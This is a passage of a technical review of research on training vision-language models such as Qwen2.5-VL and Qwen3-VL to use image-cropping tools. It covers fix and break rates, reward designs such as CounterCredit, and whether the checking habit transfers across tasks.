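| | Qwen2.5-VL, before | Qwen2.5-VL, after | Qwen3-VL, before | Qwen3-VL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the tool | 48.4% | 63.4% | 53.0% | 69.3% |
| Right with the tool available | 41.9% | 65.4% | 61.2% | 74.2% |
| Fix rate of calls | 9.7% | 13.2% | 41.1% | 36.6% |
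| Break rate of calls | 39.8% | 4.4% | 15.7% | 6.8% |

Before training, Qwen2.5-VL scored 6.4 points lower with the tool than without it. After training, it scored 2.0 points higher with the tool. Qwen3-VL's gain from the tool shrank from 8.3 points to 4.9. In both models, the 95% confidence intervals for the break rates before and after training don't overlap, but those for the fix rates do. Training clearly made tool calls less harmful, but there is no clear sign that it made them better at fixing the remaining errors.

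Ma and colleagues also calculate how much of the total change comes from the tool. They measure how far tool-free accuracy and the gap G each move from their starting values, and add up the absolute sizes of these movements over training. The movement of G makes up 0.30 of the total for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL. Because these shares use absolute sizes, they don't show the direction of the change. The tool became more useful relative to answering without it for Qwen2.5-VL, but less useful for Qwen3-VL.

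They conclude that the models learned to "safely coexist" with the tool instead of mastering it. That may understate how much the harm fell. Based on the rates in the table, and ignoring the time and compute needed to run the tool, the break-even chance of error, b / (f + b), fell from 80% to 25% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 28% to 16% for Qwen3-VL. These figures are rough because the rates come only from questions on which each model chose to crop, but they suggest that a check is now worth making on many more questions.

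Most of the corrections also seem genuine. Two PhD students and Gemini 3 Pro examined the 269 errors that tool calls had fixed at the final checkpoints. They agreed that the crop had helped in 63% of Qwen2.5-VL's 82 cases and 93% of Qwen3-VL's 187.

### The errors that remained

On three of the benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL got the same 370 questions wrong without the tool, both before and after training, and with the tool available. It called the tool on 99 of them. Two of the researchers labelled all 99 and a random 100 of the other 271.

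| Did the model call the tool? | Label | Number |
|---|---|---|
| No | It should have | 82 of 100 |
| No | Not clearly a missed call | 18 of 100 |
| Yes | Wrong crop | 52 of 99 |
| Yes | Right crop, wrong answer | 37 of 99 |
| Yes | Right crop, but the target was still too small or unclear | 10 of 99 |

If the sample is representative, the model failed to call the tool when it should have in about 60% of the 370 errors, made the wrong crop in 14%, and misread the crop in 10%. But the label "should have called" reflects what a person could have done with the tool. At the model's own fix rate of 13%, cropping in all of the roughly 220 missed cases would have corrected about 30, and probably fewer, because these were the hardest questions.

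The model would therefore also need to get better at choosing where to crop and at reading the crops. Helm and Gurevych (2026), in *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*, studied where models crop using synthetic grids of muffins and chihuahuas, in which the right region is known exactly. Recall, the share of the relevant region that the crop includes, correlated more strongly with the final score than the other measures they compared. This suggests that cutting off part of the evidence lowers the score more than including some background. Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, train tool skills first, with separate rewards for zooming, rotating, flipping and drawing, and reward right answers only in a second stage.

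Just rewarding tool calls does less. Ma and colleagues repeated the training with a bonus of 0.1 for every right answer that included a call. Qwen2.5-VL then called the tool much more often, whether or not it could already answer the question. It fixed more errors but also changed more right answers to wrong ones, and its fix rate improved only modestly. The bonus made little difference to Qwen3-VL. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports a similar result for spatial questions about photographs. A bonus like DeepEyes's raised the share of attempts with a call from about 20% to 100%, but accuracy increased only modestly.

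### The cost of describing a tool

An untrained model can do worse just because its prompt describes a tool. When Ma and colleagues described the tool to untrained models but forbade them to call it, average accuracy fell by 5.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 13.0 for Qwen3-VL. On V*, Qwen3-VL scored 82.7% without the description, 57.1% with the description but calls forbidden, and 90.1% when it could use the tool.

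The larger loss is probably weak evidence of distraction. Qwen3-VL had learned to crop, so the ban stopped it from doing what it would normally do after reading such a description. When calls were allowed, it lost a right answer without making a call on only about one question in a hundred. Qwen2.5-VL is a clearer case of interference, because it lost more right answers without making a call even when it could use the tool, and the losses shrank during training.

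In the four-condition test of unprompted checking, the difference between the no-tool and unasked conditions therefore includes the effects of both the description and the checks. A developer can distinguish the two effects by counting answers that changed with a tool call separately from those that changed without one, as in the identity.

### Would the models have improved anyway?

If most of the improvement appears without the tool, it may not depend on tool training. Ma and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL on the same questions with no tool. Without tools at test time, these versions scored 0.8 points higher than the tool-trained ones for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.3 points lower for Qwen3-VL. Practice with crops therefore seems to have added almost nothing to how well the models read an uncropped image.

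This may not hold for every task. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, tool use also fell toward zero under ordinary reinforcement learning while accuracy rose, but final accuracy was lower when the model had no tools from the start. Tools might help a model early in training even if it later stops using them.

*Tool-to-Self* (Cui, Dong and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses this possibility. Its training method gradually withdraws each tool and rewards the model for predicting what the tool would have returned. The finished model uses no tools and did better than the tool-using models in the paper's comparison. It answers faster, but its predicted tool results, like BEE's predicted tokens, can't serve as independent checks.

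### Is the test too hard?

The fix rates may also be flat because the set of errors changes. As a model improves, it stops failing the easier questions, and the ones it still fails are harder to fix with any tool.

Suppose a model gets 40 questions wrong, and a tool call fixes 60% of the 20 easier ones and 20% of the 20 harder ones, or 40% overall. Training then teaches it to answer 15 of the easier ones correctly without the tool. If its skill with the tool doesn't change, its fix rate on the remaining 25 errors drops to 28%. So if the fix rate stays level after training, the model may have become better at using the tool.

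Ma and colleagues anticipated this and tried two other sets of questions. On the questions the model had got wrong before training, the share of right answers after a tool call rose substantially. But by then the model could answer many of them without the tool, so the crop may not have caused the improvement. On questions that the model failed both before training and at the current checkpoint, they saw little improvement, but that set gets harder as it shrinks. A cleaner comparison would take the questions still unsolved at the end and measure how often each earlier checkpoint corrected its answers to them with a call.

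Increasing a model's size, like giving it more training, can affect answering and correcting differently. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) reports a test in which false statements about an image appear in a model's own reasoning. The Qwen3.5 models' accuracy on ordinary questions about the images levelled off at about 80% from 4 billion parameters upward. Their rate of recovery from the false statements was 37% at 4 and 9 billion parameters and only 50% at 35 billion.

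### Do the tools cause the gains in other studies?

Several other teams found that some trained models do as well without their tools. *PRIOR* (2026) compares three models trained on different demonstrations and then with the same kind of reinforcement learning. On 6,431 questions, they scored 67.7%, 67.7% and 66.2% with tools, and 67.7%, 70.6% and 68.9% without. When Zhao and colleagues retrained DeepEyes, its accuracy on HR-Bench 4K without tools rose from 69.3% to 73.5%, although the model cropped images frequently throughout training.

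*Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) went further and removed the returned pictures from training. The model writes a normal tool call but receives only a text notice that the software skipped the image. After training on 65,000 demonstrations, it averaged 71.2% on six benchmarks, compared with 69.8% for a model that received the pictures. Shao, Yang and colleagues argue that the benefit comes from the text of the call, which specifies where to look and what to find.

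That conclusion is stronger than the results support. Without this training, the same base model averaged 73.9% when it answered directly, more than either trained version. The experiment shows that the pictures weren't needed for a habit that wasn't helping, but not whether they matter for a model that uses them well.

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, give a more useful account of why training can replace some crops. They collected 2,753 errors that a correctly placed zoom fixed, and tried substitutes for the zoom on each. In one condition, the software shrank the picture to a seventeenth of its pixels before the model saw it. Enlarging the shrunken pixels, which adds tokens but no detail, still fixed 47% to 73% of these errors, depending on the benchmark. Enlarging a random region fixed 1% to 3%, and repeating the model's existing tokens for the right region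 fixed 4% to 19%.

So in many cases the input already contained the evidence but the model read it badly, and training can improve that reading. Ma and colleagues kept the vision encoder frozen, so the rise of 15 or 16 points in tool-free accuracy must come from the language model making better use of the tokens it receives. *Zooming without Zooming* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2026) trains for this directly. Larger models write questions and answers about small crops, and a smaller model learns to answer the questions from the full picture. After training on 74,000 such examples, the smaller model did better than DeepEyes and Thyme without calling a tool.

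Training can't recover detail that never reached the model. In the study by Ge and colleagues, 23% to 50% of the corrected errors needed new pixels when the first image had a seventeenth of the original pixels, and 12% to 23% did when it had a quarter.

### Tasks on which crops clearly help

The benchmarks may be part of the reason tools seem to add so little. *VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 questions about crowded streets, shelves, documents and maps, and in nearly all of them the target covers at most 1% of the picture.

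| Model | Without tools | With crops | Crops per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.3% | 56.0% | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.1% | 48.0% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.3% | 31.2% | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 8.3% | 11.4% | 1.6 |

Chen, Liu and colleagues also replaced the returned crops with black images and found that success depended on what the real crops showed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's crops corrected a net 47% of its errors, so a model can learn to correct many errors with this tool. Google has not published how it trained the model to do this. The model made most of these crops while first looking for an answer, not to check one it already had.

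Even on the easier benchmarks, a minority of calls can be more useful than the average. Wang, Peng and colleagues sorted each model's attempts on V* by whether the crops supplied useful evidence and whether the model stopped at a sensible point. For Qwen3-VL-8B, 21% of attempts met both conditions. These attempts added 7.6 points to the model's accuracy, while the rest together lowered it slightly. The sorting partly guarantees this result, because a crop counted as useful only if it moved the model toward the right answer.

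### Outcome rewards as the bottleneck

Wang, Peng and colleagues suspected that outcome rewards cause much of the problem, but noted that testing this properly would require training runs that differ only in the reward. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *When Should a VLM Look?*, using a method called CounterCredit.

For each crop in a training attempt, the software computes the model's probability of the right answer in three situations: if it answers immediately, after the real crop, and after random crops of the same size. The credit for the crop is

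min(real − immediate, real − random)

The credit is therefore high only if the model needed to look and the picture itself helped. A crop earns a bonus if its credit exceeds a small threshold and the attempt ends with the right answer. Any other crop lowers the reward by 0.05. The table compares this reward with a plain outcome reward, using the same starting model and questions.

| | Outcome reward | CounterCredit |
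|---|---|---|
| V* | 80.1% | 89.5% |
| HR-Bench 4K | 73.9% | 80.2% |
| HR-Bench 8K | 69.4% | 76.4% |
| Crops per question on V* | 1.84 | 1.78 |
| Effect of the first crop on V* accuracy, compared with answering immediately | −1.1 points | +6.8 points |

The last row is the most relevant to error correction. With the outcome reward, the model's answers were no better after the first crop than without a crop. With CounterCredit, the first crop corrected considerably more answers than it made wrong. The advantage over the outcome reward was largest for the smallest targets, at 15.8 points. The number of crops hardly changed, so the model must have learned to make better crops or to read them better.

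This is good evidence that correction was weak in the MED study because of the reward, not the tool or the model. But it comes from one laboratory and one kind of tool, and the outcome-reward result comes from a single run. Peng, Liu and colleagues also don't report fix and break rates on a fixed set of errors, which would allow a direct comparison. Their method needs a harmless substitute for each tool result. They use a random crop for images, but don't yet have a substitute for tools that return text or numbers, which include most tools for measuring pitch or length.

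### Does the habit transfer?

A developer can't train a model on every kind of check, so training would be far more useful if a model that learned to measure doubtful lengths in pictures also began to measure doubtful notes in recordings.

The ability to operate tools does seem to transfer. *AdaReasoner* (2026) trains with randomised tool definitions, then tests with tools that have new definitions but the same functions. On a task absent from training, the score rose from 28.1 to 78.9. In a text-only setting, *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that models trained to use a code interpreter only on mathematics also used it effectively in other subjects.

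Narrow training can make models worse overall. In the *OpenVisTool* (2026) tests, Thyme and DeepEyesV2 improved in their own specialties, but their averages over five types of visual task were lower than those of ordinary base models without tools. Training on a more varied set of 42,000 examples improved every base model tested. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 gained 7.1 and 14.5 points from the same tools with no extra training, so strong models may need less training to use unfamiliar tools.

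None of this shows that the inclination to check transfers, and the closest evidence is discouraging. *Open Vision Reasoner* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that first learned long reasoning from text and was then trained with reinforcement learning on images. GPT-4o examined its reasoning for habits that had carried over from language to vision. The transfer rate for backtracking, or abandoning a failed approach, rose from 2.5% to 17.3%, while the rate for verification stayed near zero. The model had no tools and could verify only by looking at the same tokens again, which may have helped too little for training to preserve the habit.

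Training on one visual check seems to help more with another when the two are similar. *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner* (2025) studies models that judge whether a picture agrees with a text. Reinforcement learning on simple checks, such as whether a named object is present, also improved checks of relations between objects, and training on relations improved the simple checks. Checks that required more complex reasoning hardly benefited from training on other tasks.

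No published study seems to have tested transfer from images to sound. Researchers could train a model that accepts both to check lengths, colours and counts in pictures, then give it recordings of single notes and a code tool with a neutral description. They could compare how often it checks notes it mishears with the rate before training, and with the rate for a model trained on the same pictures without tools. They would have to subtract any rise in checks on notes the model already hears correctly from the rise on notes it mishears.
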